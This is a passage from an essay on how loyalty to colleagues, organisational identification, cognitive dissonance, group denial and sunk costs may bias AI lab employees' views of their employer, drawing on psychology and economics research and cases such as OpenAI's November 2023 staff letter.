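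Those safeguards cover only part of what a lab employee believes. Reviewers and rival researchers can examine a paper that Ruth publishes on interpretability. Nobody reviews her opinion that the lab does more good than harm, and much of the evidence for it is confidential. That opinion also depends at least as much on predictions about competitors and governments as on technical questions, and her expertise in neural networks gives her no special skill at making those predictions.

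Lab staff also risk more by being candid than survey participants do. The Democrats who refused to credit Reagan risked nothing either way, but an employee who criticises the company by name may lose friends or a promotion. Public praise from lab staff therefore probably contains more misreporting than an anonymous survey does. Khanna and Sood note that beliefs people are reluctant to express can still influence what they do. If an employee always defends the lab in public but quietly advises a younger friend to work somewhere else, the advice is probably better evidence of what the employee believes.

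## How loyalty to colleagues affects judgement of an employer

Suppose Ruth learns that some colleagues she has lunch with skipped a safety test. She might think this is serious but keep quiet to protect them, or she might come to think the test didn't matter. An outsider couldn't tell from her silence which she believed.

Most research on loyalty at work measures what people do, such as whether they lie for their employer or report wrongdoing. It is evidence about their judgement only if the people who lied or kept quiet had first persuaded themselves that nothing was wrong.

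### Doing wrong for the company

Organisational identification is the degree to which people define themselves by the organisation they belong to. Researchers usually measure it by asking employees how much they agree that, for example, criticism of the company feels like a personal insult. An engineer can be fond of her colleagues without identifying much with the company, though the two often go together.

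Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, expected people who identify strongly with their employer to be more willing to act unethically on its behalf, for example by hiding damaging information from the public. In two field studies, they found that the effect of identification depended on how strongly employees believed in returning favours. Those who identified with the company and also felt they should repay good treatment were the most willing.

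In later studies, estimates vary of how strongly identifying with an employer is linked to willingness to do wrong for it. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) combined 31 samples with 8,861 people and found an average correlation of 0.19. As a rough guide, if employees were split into two halves by how strongly they identify with their employer, about 56 per cent of the more identified half would be more willing than the typical employee to do wrong for the company, compared with 44 per cent of the other half. The link was no stronger among people who had worked for their employer longer.

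Self-interest seems to matter more than attachment to the employer. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), another meta-analysis, compared two explanations of why people do wrong for an employer. They may want to benefit a company that they identify with and that has treated them well, or they may expect to benefit themselves. Measures related to the first explanation had an average correlation of 0.09 with such behaviour, compared with 0.33 for measures related to the second. This counts somewhat against the view that attachment distorts lab employees' judgement more than owning shares does, although having a self-interested character is not the same as owning shares.

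Much of this research relies on what employees admit about themselves. Someone who would lie to protect the company's reputation might also lie in a survey about it, which would hide part of the effect of loyalty. People who readily admit to selfishness may also readily admit to misconduct, which would exaggerate the effect of self-interest. Someone who has lied for a company may also identify with it more afterwards.

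We also can't tell from these correlations whether employees know that they are doing wrong. In *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, a theoretical paper, Umphress and Bingham suggest that identification may work through "neutralization", in which people overlook the moral content of an unethical act. Ruth would be doing this if she came to see the skipped test as a scheduling decision. Her judgement would change first, and that would lead to her conduct. But the correlation would be the same if employees knew that the test mattered and lied about it anyway.

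*Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the harms of identifying strongly with an organisation, describes how people who meet their needs almost entirely through belonging to it may suppress their own feelings of dissent. They still have doubts, at least at first, but no longer pay attention to them.

### Who reports wrongdoing

Reporting a colleague can set fairness to everyone against loyalty to one person or group. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, asked 83 people how likely they would be to report seven offences, which ranged from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to report averaged 5.3 for a stranger, 4.5 for a close friend and 4.3 for a close relative. People who valued fairness over loyalty were somewhat more willing to report overall, with a correlation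 of 0.28.

To test whether these values affect willingness to report, the researchers randomly assigned 142 other people to write a short essay on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. Those who argued for justice scored 4.98 on willingness to report, compared with 4.47 for those who argued for loyalty. The essays made the most difference when the culprit was a relative (4.4 against 3.6) or a friend (4.7 against 4.0), and hardly any when it was a stranger. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 151 people, presenting the essay and the questions as separate studies to make the purpose harder to guess. The overall effect shrank from about half a standard deviation to about a third.

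Their last experiment involved a real decision. First, 157 online workers wrote about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among fellow workers. They then saw careless work that another worker had supposedly done, and answered on a seven-point scale whether the researchers should block this worker from future studies and whether the worker had broken any rules. The average score was 4.36 in the fairness group and 3.72 in the loyalty group.

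Answering the question about rules requires a judgement, so if writing about loyalty made people less likely to see a broken rule, it affected their judgement as well as their willingness to report one. But Waytz and colleagues averaged the two answers, so their result doesn't show how much of the difference came from each. Participants also spent a few minutes writing about a stranger, whereas Ruth has known her colleagues for three years.

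*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analysed the answers of 42,020 US government employees to a 2010 survey. Of these, 3,770 had seen illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency in the previous year. The paper compared 1,764 who had reported it to someone able to act with 1,312 who had not reported it to anyone.

The survey measured loyalty by asking how much worries such as harming the agency's reputation, damaging relationships with co-workers or seeming disloyal would affect a decision to report wrongdoing. For each extra point on this four-point scale, the odds that someone had reported the wrongdoing were 12 per cent lower. Of the people in the comparison, 57 per cent had reported it, so one extra point of loyalty corresponds to a fall to about 54 per cent. One extra point on a five-point scale of concern for others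 and for society corresponds to a rise to about 64 per cent. When the researchers allowed for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost, the link with concern for others remained statistically significant by the usual standard, but the link with loyalty did not.

Loyalty mattered more when people only imagined reporting someone. In a second study, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 employed people what they would do if they saw unethical behaviour at work, and loyalty predicted their answers better than any of 13 other factors, including fear of reprisal. Yet when the participants rated how important each factor would be, loyalty came eleventh. A lab employee who lists the pressures on her own judgement may also underrate loyalty.

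The federal survey can show whether loyalty silences people who have recognised a problem, but not whether it stops them from recognising one. Its main comparison includes only people who had already recognised that something was wrong. If loyalty had kept an official from seeing a colleague's spending as waste, she would have said that she saw no wrongdoing, as 34,463 people did, and the researchers would have left her out.

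Loyalty can also encourage reporting. Dungan and colleagues mention an experiment by Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman in which prompting people to think about loyalty to their group made them more willing to report unethical behaviour. Someone loyal to a group may think that exposing wrongdoing protects it. Waytz and colleagues suggest encouraging whistleblowers to think of a "larger loyalty" to society. If Ruth feels loyal mainly to her lunch companions, she has a reason to keep quiet about the skipped test, but loyalty to the lab's stated purpose would give her a reason to report it.

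### Whether friends should believe the best

Some philosophers think that a good friend sometimes believes better of a person than the evidence supports. If they are right, Ruth's generous opinion of her colleagues could be part of being a good friend, even if it is a mistake.

In *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, Soter (2025) gives the example of Mateo, whose best friend Shelby may have cheated in a statistics exam. A reliable teaching assistant saw Shelby staring at her inner arm, where there is now a smudge of ink. Shelby has cheated before and lied about it, and she scored much higher than usual. Mateo thinks she probably cheated, but he feels he owes it to her to believe she didn't.

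Simon Keller (2004) and Sarah Stroud (2006) argued that friendship can make this demand. Keller says people want a friend who is really on their side, "not one who's good at faking it", as Soter quotes him. If Mateo defends Shelby to everyone while privately thinking she is guilty, he is faking it. Stroud thinks that friendship involves a commitment to believing in a friend's goodness. Good friends look for kind explanations of each other's behaviour that they wouldn't look for with a stranger. Both accept that someone may be unable to meet the highest standards of friendship and of reasoning at once.

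Keller (2018) defends the view further in *Belief for Someone Else's Sake* by asking what friendship is for. He thinks it helps people cope with not being fully virtuous, and that in some perfectly good friendships people are therefore willing to adjust their beliefs for each other's benefit, even if this makes the beliefs less likely to fit the evidence.

Nomy Arpaly and Anna Brinkerhoff think philosophers have overrated this kind of partiality. Shelby's need for support isn't evidence that she is innocent, so it gives Mateo no reason to believe it. He also needs an accurate view of her to be a useful friend. If she cheated because she is failing the course, he can hardly help her while believing she is doing well. And people can't simply decide what to believe. Mateo can choose to look for evidence in Shelby's favour, but he can't be sure he will find any.

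Some positions fall in between. Jason Kawall argues in *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* (2013) that the demands of friendship and of good reasoning don't really clash, because friendship requires at most a modest bias, which can stay within reasonable bounds. Soter thinks that Mateo owes Shelby acceptance rather than belief. He can privately keep his estimate that she cheated without letting it guide what he says, how he treats her or what he dwells on. She compares this to holding in anger, which takes effort for as long as the anger lasts.

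Many people seem to agree with Keller and Stroud. Soter cites studies in which participants said that a close friend should hold more optimistic beliefs than the participants thought the evidence allowed. Ruth's colleagues may expect the same of her.

Even if friendship makes such demands, they don't extend to the lab. Ruth can believe that her colleagues are honest, kind and careful, and still conclude that the company makes the world worse by pushing its competitors to move faster. Shaya Zarkesh reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic, whose staff he considers altruistic. An employee who feels that criticising the company means betraying her friends is confusing her judgement of the company with her judgement of them.

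The claim that Ruth's friends skipped a test because they were behind schedule is different because it is about them, so Keller and Stroud's argument gives her some reason to hold back. But people outside the friendship whom an unsafe model could hurt also have a claim on her judgement. Soter's proposal doesn't help much if Ruth is one of the people deciding whether to release the model, because she would have to act on her real estimate, and acceptance requires her not to.

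The modest bias Kawall describes can also add up to a large one if Ruth applies it repeatedly, even if none of her judgements looks far wrong on its own. Suppose she starts by putting the chance that the team is careless at 10 per cent. Over two years she hears of five separate lapses, each twice as likely if the team is careless as if it is careful. She should then put the chance at 78 per cent. If she gives her friends the benefit of the doubt each time, and treats each lapse as only 1.5 times as likely, she ends up at 46 per cent.

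Acceptance carries a similar risk. To stand by Shelby, Mateo tries not to dwell on the last time she cheated and thinks instead about how determined she was to do well. If Ruth does this for a team over several years, she will probably notice and remember less of the evidence against it. The accurate estimate she meant to keep to herself will then also become too favourable.

### How denial spreads through a team

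Friendship might explain why Ruth is lenient towards particular people. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) describes how a whole team could ignore bad news even if its members had no affection for one another.

In his model, everyone on a team sees the same news about a joint project. If the news is bad, each person either faces it or puts it out of mind, and then decides whether to keep working on the project. The project eventually does good or harm. Until then, people feel hope or dread in proportion to what they expect to happen. Ignoring bad news therefore makes the wait more pleasant, but it also leads people to work on something they should have dropped.

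Each person's final payoff from the project is

θ[αe + (1 − α)ē],

where θ is the value of the project, which can be negative. The person's own effort, e, is 1 if they work on the project and 0 if they don't, and ē is the share of the others who work on it. The number α measures how much a person's payoff depends on their own work. When α is small, it depends mostly on what everyone else does.

For example, suppose Ruth belongs to a team of five in which everyone's work counts equally, so α is 0.2. The project is worth 10 to each member if the news is good and −10 if it is bad. Good news has a probability of 80 per cent, but in this example the news turns out to be bad. The effort of working on the project counts as a loss of 1, and hope or dread is worth a quarter of the payoff a person expects. These numbers are invented, but they meet the model's conditions.

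Suppose first that Ruth's four colleagues face the news and stop work. If she does too, her payoff is 0. If she ignores the news, her effort lowers her payoff by 1 and the damage from her work lowers it by 2, but she expects to gain 10, and that hope raises it by 2.5. Her payoff is then −0.5, so she does better to face the news.

Now suppose that her colleagues ignore the news and carry on. Ruth will lose 8 from their work whatever she does. If she faces this, she loses another 2 to dread, for a total of −10. If she ignores the news too, she loses 1 to effort and the damage rises to 10, but she feels hope. The hope is weaker than before, because she knows she ignores bad news and can't fully trust her optimism. She puts the chance that the project is good at 80 per cent and expects a gain of 6, so her hope is worth 1.5. Her total is −9.5, slightly better than if she faced the truth.

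| | Ruth faces the bad news | Ruth ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Her colleagues face it | 0 | −0.5 |
| Her colleagues ignore it | −10 | −9.5 |

Ignoring the news makes Ruth worse off by 3 in effort and extra damage, whether or not her colleagues are realistic. It improves her feelings by 2.5 if they are realistic and by 3.5 if they aren't, because in the second case it also spares her the dread of what they are doing. Their denial makes the truth more frightening, which gives her more reason to avoid it. Bénabou calls this mutually assured delusion.

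The team can therefore settle into either facing the news or ignoring it, because nobody gains by being the only one to do otherwise. This is true even when everyone ignores the news, though they would all be much better off if they faced it together. Neither outcome depends on people copying colleagues who might know more, since they all saw the same news.

Denial spreads in this way only when other people's mistakes do harm. If the project were still mildly useful despite the bad news, Ruth would benefit from the extra work her overoptimistic colleagues put in, and she would find the news easier to accept.

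Bénabou also argues that in teams with a leader, realism and denial spread mostly from leaders to staff. An employee may lose her job if her managers make a bad bet, but the managers lose little if one employee is too optimistic.

The model also offers an explanation of why groups punish dissenters. Once people have ignored bad news and done the work, a colleague who reminds them of the news only causes them dread. But they would be better off agreeing to protect dissenters before any news arrives. With the numbers above, a team that always acknowledges bad news averages a payoff of 9.2 per person, compared with 6.5 for a team that always ignores it. Part of the difference arises even when the news is good, because people who ignore bad news can never be sure that good news is real.

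### Denial about the lab's role

Many AI lab employees, such as Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, talk openly about the danger of AI, so any denial they share is more likely to be about their employer's part in it.

To apply Bénabou's model here, suppose the bad news is evidence that Ruth's lab is making a catastrophe more likely. If her colleagues would keep building the same systems anyway, accepting the evidence means dreading something she can't stop. The evidence is less frightening if the lab would change course in response. A believable commitment to pause could therefore make staff more willing to consider evidence against their company, and dropping one, as Anthropic did, could make them less willing. This is an extrapolation, because Bénabou's main examples are companies such as Enron and the banks involved in the 2008 financial crisis.

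The model also leaves out Ruth's stake in beliefs that are part of her identity, though it covers her hopes for a project.

Employees of several competing labs think power over AI is safer with their company than with whoever would replace it. This belief could be true at more than one lab, because two labs could both be better than a third that would take their place, even though the employees can't all be working for the most responsible lab.

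Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. Some of his best evidence that insiders can be sincerely wrong comes from research on the American housing bubble. Mid-level managers whose business was turning mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than real estate lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. They were risking their own money, so they probably believed in the market. It is less clear that they got this belief from one another, because people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to choose the job.

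### OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling on the board to resign and threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. Altman soon returned as chief executive.

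More than nine in ten employees took the same side, though not necessarily out of loyalty. The board had told staff very little about its reasons, so most signatories could not have weighed them. They may have reasonably judged that a board should go if it nearly destroys a company without explaining why. That judgement concerns the board's competence and is little evidence of whether Altman had been honest.

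Colleagues also put pressure on one another. Business Insider reported that a group of long-serving employees drafted the letter and phoned others late at night to urge them to sign, and that some staff felt pushed into it. The pressure would have grown with every signature. An employee who agreed with the board could say so at little risk when 100 colleagues had signed, but once 650 had signed, she faced staying behind in a company that might barely exist. She could sensibly sign without changing her mind, so this process differs from the one in Bénabou's model.

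Another explanation is money. Investors were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Employees therefore had reason to sign whether they wanted to save their friends' jobs or their own payout.

Neither old friendships nor the share sale seems to explain the whole result. According to one OpenAI employee, the company has roughly doubled in size every year. If that was true in 2023, about 385 of the 770 employees had been there for less than a year. Only about 70 people didn't sign, so even if all of them were newcomers, more than four-fifths of the newcomers signed. Newcomers had had little time to make close friends or earn shares they could sell, but they had jobs to lose, future shares that depended on the company surviving, and colleagues phoning them.

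Signing did not commit anyone to a favourable view of OpenAI either. Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, publicly said that the board should resign. Six months later he left, complaining that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

### When a job is just a job

All these accounts of loyalty assume that employees care how their company affects the world. An OpenAI employee has argued that most people don't think about their work this way. They avoid projects they consider doomed and like working on fashionable ones, but they rarely have strong beliefs about where the work is leading. The employee doubted that a typical Amazon worker has firm opinions about the future of delivery drones, and argued that people care about their pay, enjoying their work, having pleasant co-workers, and their families and homes.

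On this view, many lab employees disagree with their own chief executives about the risk of extinction because they don't spend their days arguing about it, so a taboo isn't needed to explain the disagreement. A company that grows as fast as OpenAI also hires whole groups of people from Google or Amazon, who bring those companies' habits and tend to stick together.

Someone replied that AI differs from delivery drones because a catastrophe would also affect the employees. But people often fail to form opinions about things that could affect them greatly, and more often fail to act on them.

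A better reply is that OpenAI's founders talked about the dangers of advanced AI, and many early employees cared about those dangers. The employee who made the objection also said that many people who fear extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often become stressed and leave, mostly because they feel sidelined. If so, the remaining staff are indifferent partly because people who cared more stayed away or left.

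Indifference also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Suppose Dev maintains the billing system at Ruth's lab. When surveyed, he says the lab is good for the world because the people he works with seem decent. He isn't attached to the lab's mission and would probably change his answer if a friend gave him a good argument. But he has never looked into the question, so an outsider learns almost nothing from his approval.

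Ruth has looked into it and has more to lose from an unwelcome answer. If identification with an employer distorts judgement, it should distort hers more than Dev's. But the people who identify most with a lab's mission may also care most about people outside the lab. In the federal survey, concern for others was more strongly linked to reporting wrongdoing than loyalty was to keeping quiet. If that holds at AI labs, a safety researcher who cares deeply about the mission may be more likely than Dev to report a skipped test, provided she still recognises that skipping it is wrong.

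## How mission identity and past choices make an employer hard to doubt

The longer Ruth stays at her lab, the more she would have to regret if it turned out to do harm. Accepting equally strong evidence against the lab would therefore be more painful in her third year than in her first month.

Economists have modelled how people's stake in an identity or a past choice could affect what they believe, and psychologists have tested whether past choices do affect beliefs. Several of the best-known psychological findings are weaker than textbooks suggest.

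### Workers who decide that a dangerous job is safe

In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled workers in a dangerous trade. They assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, and that people have some control over their beliefs, for example by choosing what to read. They also assumed that beliefs last once adopted.

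The workers know the risk when they take the job. But fear is unpleasant, so they have a reason to decide afterward that the job is safe. Workers who have decided this don't buy safety equipment when it later becomes available.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A worker without protection loses an average of 5 a year to injuries. If he admits the danger, he also lives with fear, which he counts as a loss of 4 a year. From the second year, he can buy equipment for 3 that removes both the danger and the fear. Over two years, his losses total 12 (5 + 4 + 3) if he admits the danger and 10 (5 + 5) if he denies it. Denial leaves him 2 worse off in the second year because he doesn't buy the equipment, but it spares him the 4 from fear in the first. If he lost 8 a year to injuries instead of 5, the totals would be 15 and 16, and he would do better to admit the danger.

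A law requiring the equipment in the second year would cut the cost of denial from 10 to 8. The worker would be better off, even though he considers the rule pointless. This is how Akerlof and Dickens explain why safety laws can benefit the workers they restrict.

Ruth also knew the risk beforehand, since she had heard the argument that labs make a catastrophe more likely. She would feel guilt as well as fear, and her equivalent of buying equipment might be changing jobs or fighting for longer safety tests. But the worker in the model harms his own health if he is wrong, which limits his denial. Ruth's mistake would mostly harm other people, so under the model she has less reason to be realistic unless she cares about them nearly as much as about herself.

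### Identity as an asset

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011) helps explain why doubt could get harder as the years pass, which Akerlof and Dickens's model does not. The paper treats a person's belief about who they are as an asset.

On one account, people are unsure of their own deepest values and forget how strongly they once felt, so they judge themselves partly by what they have done. Ruth can't directly measure how much she cares about preventing a disaster, but she remembers turning down a secure university post and concludes that she must care a great deal. Her past actions have also given her things like specialised skills and a place among people with the same purpose, which are worth more to her if she does care that much.

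Bénabou and Tirole's model concerns beliefs about a person's own values. It also fits a belief about an employer if the person's identity depends on it, as Ruth's does. Suppose she gets satisfaction worth

pA

from her work, where A is everything she has built up by serving the mission and p is her confidence that it served a good cause. If she accepts evidence that lowers her confidence to p′, she loses (p − p′)A. Accepting it is worthwhile, for her own peace of mind and career, only if

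g > (p − p′)A,

where g is what she gains by acting on it.

Suppose each year at the lab adds 10 to A, the evidence would cut Ruth's confidence from 80 to 50 per cent, and finding more useful work is worth 6 to her. After one year, she would lose 3 by accepting the evidence, less than the 6 she would gain. After two years, the loss would be 6 and she would break even. After three, it would be 9, giving her a reason to explain the evidence away, even though neither the evidence nor the value of the other job has changed.

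This calculation works only if Ruth has already glimpsed the evidence. Before she opens a report, she can't expect it to lower her confidence on average, because it might just as well be reassuring. The calculation therefore explains why she might forget or dismiss bad news better than it explains why she might refuse to look. To explain refusal, we also have to assume that she would feel a loss of pride more strongly than an equal gain.

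The model also predicts that people who have invested a lot in an identity will keep investing in it, even when the returns no longer justify the effort. When Ruth has doubts, she might volunteer to speak at a recruiting event. The talk reassures her that she is committed and gives her more to lose the next time she has doubts.

But g can grow too, because a founder who stops believing in the company might be able to change its course, whereas a junior engineer can only leave. Long-serving staff have also seen more of the company, so they may have good reason to give any one report less weight. Indirect evidence suggests that years of service matter less than the model implies. In the meta-analysis by Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, the link between identifying with an employer and willingness to do wrong for it was no stronger among people who had worked there longer.

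### Arguing against one's own opinion

Cognitive dissonance is discomfort at holding a belief that clashes with another belief or with something one has done. Leon Festinger, the psychologist who proposed the theory in 1957, thought people often relieve this discomfort by changing the belief. In a 1959 experiment, he and a colleague paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. The students paid $1 later rated the task more highly than those paid $20. Festinger argued that $20 was enough to explain the lie, so the better-paid students had no need to change their opinion of the task.

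Later researchers mostly used a method called induced compliance, asking people to write an essay against their own opinion and varying how free the writers felt to refuse. The theory predicts that writers who feel free to refuse will change their minds more, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. If so, the effect should be strong in people who chose to join an AI lab and could leave whenever they liked.

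The evidence for this prediction came largely from small experiments. One from 1983, in which students argued for a campus alcohol ban they opposed, had only 30 participants and found an implausibly large effect. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated it with improvements in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and used data from 3,822 in the main comparison.

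Most of the laboratories told students that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees. One group had to write arguments for the rise. A second group wrote the same kind of arguments after a reminder that they could refuse. A third group, who also heard that they could refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Everyone then rated their agreement with the rise from 1 to 9:

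| | Average agreement with the rise |
|---|---|
| Told to argue for it | 2.66 |
| Free to refuse, but argued for it | 2.60 |
| Free to refuse, wrote about other policies | 2.14 |

Students who were reminded that they could decline to write the essay rated their freedom to do so at 6.5 out of 9, compared with 4.4 for those who simply received instructions. But feeling freer to refuse made no difference to the result, even though Vaidis and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to detect a small effect. Leaving out students who had refused or ignored the instructions didn't change this.

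Arguing for the rise made students like it more. Most students had also given their opinion at least a week earlier. Those who argued for the rise moved about one point in its favour, compared with half a point for those who wrote about other policies.

A defender of dissonance theory could still explain that shift by saying that even the students under instruction felt partly free, and that both groups who argued for the rise felt more conflicted than the group who didn't. However, among students who were free to refuse and argued for the rise, those who felt more conflicted ended up less favourable to it. If people change their minds to relieve discomfort, one might expect the reverse, although students who had already found relief may have played down their discomfort when asked afterwards. A simpler explanation is that thinking of arguments for something makes it seem more reasonable,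 which could also explain why debaters come to believe the side they have to defend.

The shift was also modest, and the students still opposed higher fees after arguing for them. Ruth has defended her lab to friends and classmates for three years, which might have a larger effect than five minutes of typing, but this experiment can't show how much larger. The result does count against the idea that her opinion must be especially distorted because she joined freely.

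### Whether choosing something makes people like it more

An employee who joins a lab usually already thinks well of it, so choosing between options is closer to Ruth's situation than writing an essay against her own opinion would be. In experiments dating back to 1956, people rated several items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated them again. They tended to like the chosen item more than before and the rejected one less.

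For decades, psychologists took this as proof that people justify their choices. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out an error in that reasoning. Suppose someone slightly prefers one of two posters, but her first ratings are too rough to show it. She picks the one she prefers, and her second ratings reflect that preference a little better. The gap between the two posters' ratings grows, even though her opinion of them never changed.

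Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, pooled results from experiments designed to avoid this error and still found that choosing something makes people like it more. So Ruth's decision to join may have improved her opinion of the lab somewhat. But much of the difference between her opinion and that of someone who turned the lab down could have existed before either chose.

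### The flood that never came

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, offers vivid evidence that committed people struggle to give up a belief. The three psychologists and their paid observers infiltrated a group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that aliens had warned her of a great flood coming on 21 December 1954. Believers expected flying saucers to rescue them before the flood. Some had given up a great deal, including Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job for promoting the prophecy.

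When no saucers came, Martin announced a new message that the group's goodness had saved the world. According to the book, the most committed members then became firmer believers and, though they had avoided publicity before, began eagerly seeking converts.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' notes in Festinger's newly unsealed papers. (This Thomas Kelly is an independent scholar, not the philosopher who wrote *Bias*.) He found that the group had tried hard to win converts before the flood was due. Laughead had sent announcements to magazines, and members had spent a long session trying to persuade five visiting teenagers that they were among the elect. The group broke up soon after the predicted date. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and the 24 volumes of her teachings that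 followers later compiled contain no defense of the prophecy.

The researchers also helped to produce the behaviour they reported. Martin's followers regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority. On the night of the failure, he told Laughead that he was struggling with doubt and begged him for reassurance. Laughead replied by describing the job and reputation he had sacrificed, and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Because he was trying to reassure Riecken, the remark is weaker evidence that past investment prevents doubt than it would be if he had made it unprompted. Martin produced her new message only after Riecken returned to the house and declared that his faith was restored.

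Kelly concludes that the psychologists knowingly misrepresented what happened. His evidence against the book's main claims is strong, but it doesn't show that sacrifice has no effect on belief. Members accepted the new message for at least a few days. Martin and the Laugheads gave up the prophecy but kept believing in aliens and psychic messages, and Kelly found no record that either Laughead formally recanted. An AI lab employee could similarly lose faith in one company's plan without questioning the wider belief that careful people should build powerful AI.

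It is also unusually hard to deny that a predicted flood didn't come. In an online discussion of Kelly's article, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a commenter contrasted predictions that anyone can check with those that take a lot of research and data to test. The claim that a lab makes the world safer is hard to test in this way. No set date will force Ruth to admit that it was false, so she could keep believing it much longer than Martin's followers believed the prophecy.

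### Putting more into a failing project

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already been put in. People may do this because they have spent time or money they can't get back (a sunk cost), or because they are personally responsible for the decision to spend it. These two causes usually occur together, but an experiment can separate them.

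In 1976, the management researcher Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as the finance chief of a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, and the other half read that a predecessor had made that choice. Staw then told each student that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million, while those whose predecessor had chosen it gave it between $9 million and $10 million.

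Both groups knew the first $10 million was gone, so sunk cost can't explain the difference. Staw argued that people responsible for a bad choice try to prove themselves right.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested the effect of sunk cost in a field experiment published in 1985. They randomly gave discounts to some people buying season tickets at a university theatre. Those who paid full price went to an average of about 4.1 of the first five plays, compared with 3.3 for those who got discounts. Both groups had chosen to buy season tickets and differed only in how much they had paid.

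A meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues (2012), *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, linked both personal responsibility and sunk costs to greater commitment across decades of research. A separate meta-analysis by Roth, Robbert and Straus (2015) also found an overall sunk-cost effect. These averages may be too high because journals have tended to publish positive results.

Direct attempts to replicate Staw's experiment have had less success. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated it with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the projects that looked more promising. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

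Staw's result may also have a more innocent explanation. Students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one. Many who inherited a predecessor's choice would have picked the other, so they had less reason to keep funding it. In *Preference-Based Escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) found that the effect of responsibility disappeared once they controlled for which option people had preferred. Persisting with a choice because one still thinks it was right isn't self-justification, even if it looks the same to an observer.

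Ruth has mostly put effort into her lab, and the evidence that past effort has the same effect as past spending is even weaker. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier finding that people were more likely to stick with a choice when it had taken more mental work, but repeated attempts to reproduce that finding failed.

### Joining and staying

Responsibility for past choices and sunk cost would affect different employees of the same lab. Suppose Ruth joined a lab because she decided it was good for the world, and then talked others into working there. Maya did neither, and arrived on the same day as Ruth because the lab bought her start-up. They have worked equally hard for three years, so their sunk costs are similar. Ruth should find it harder than Maya to criticise the lab if responsibility matters most, but they should find it about equally hard if sunk cost does.

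Simply comparing their opinions would mislead, because Ruth chose the lab partly because she approved of it. A fair test would be to record what applicants and people who arrived through acquisitions thought of the lab on their first day, then compare how each group reacted to the same bad news later.

After joining, employees also make more decisions that they feel pressure to justify, such as designing a safety test, recruiting a friend or defending a launch in public. Companies could reduce this pressure by having someone else decide whether to continue a project. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organisation and found support for it under some conditions (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*).

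A newcomer may not be as independent as she looks, though. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Brian Gunia, Niro Sivanathan and Adam Galinsky found that people invested more in someone else's failing decision when they felt psychologically connected to that person. If Ruth asks one of the classmates she recruited to review her project, the classmate may want to prove Ruth right.

### People who leave have a choice to justify too

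Resigning is also a choice, and someone who has given up a lab job has a reason to believe that the lab was bad enough to justify leaving. If dissonance, identity or escalation of commitment makes staff too favourable to their employer, the same process could make former staff too critical.

Zarkesh says that some of his doubts about Anthropic grew much stronger in the three months after he left. During that time he was learning from outsiders, but he also had a resignation to justify. Writing to his former colleagues may have strengthened his views further, as writing about tuition fees strengthened the students' views.

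Joe Benton published his criticism of Anthropic two weeks after leaving, so he is less likely to have relied on things he learned after he left. The criticism could still involve self-justification, because people in these experiments change their opinions within minutes.

The best way to tell whether people who quit a lab came to see it more clearly or are justifying their exit is to look at what they believed before they decided to leave. Suppose Ruth privately records each month how likely she thinks it is that her lab does more good than harm. She writes 70 per cent in January and 40 per cent in June, resigns in July, and writes 15 per cent in September. A wish to justify resigning can't explain the fall from 70 to 40, unless she had already decided to leave. The fall from 40 to 15 might come from new evidence or from wanting to believe she was right to resign.

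Such records exist, but outsiders rarely see them. Mrinank Sharma writes in *Why I Left Anthropic* that the company constantly faces pressure to set aside what matters most. He says that he described this in more detail in two internal documents, one of them about transparency and accountability inside the company, and that confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. If the documents make the same criticism, they would show that he had this view while he still worked there.

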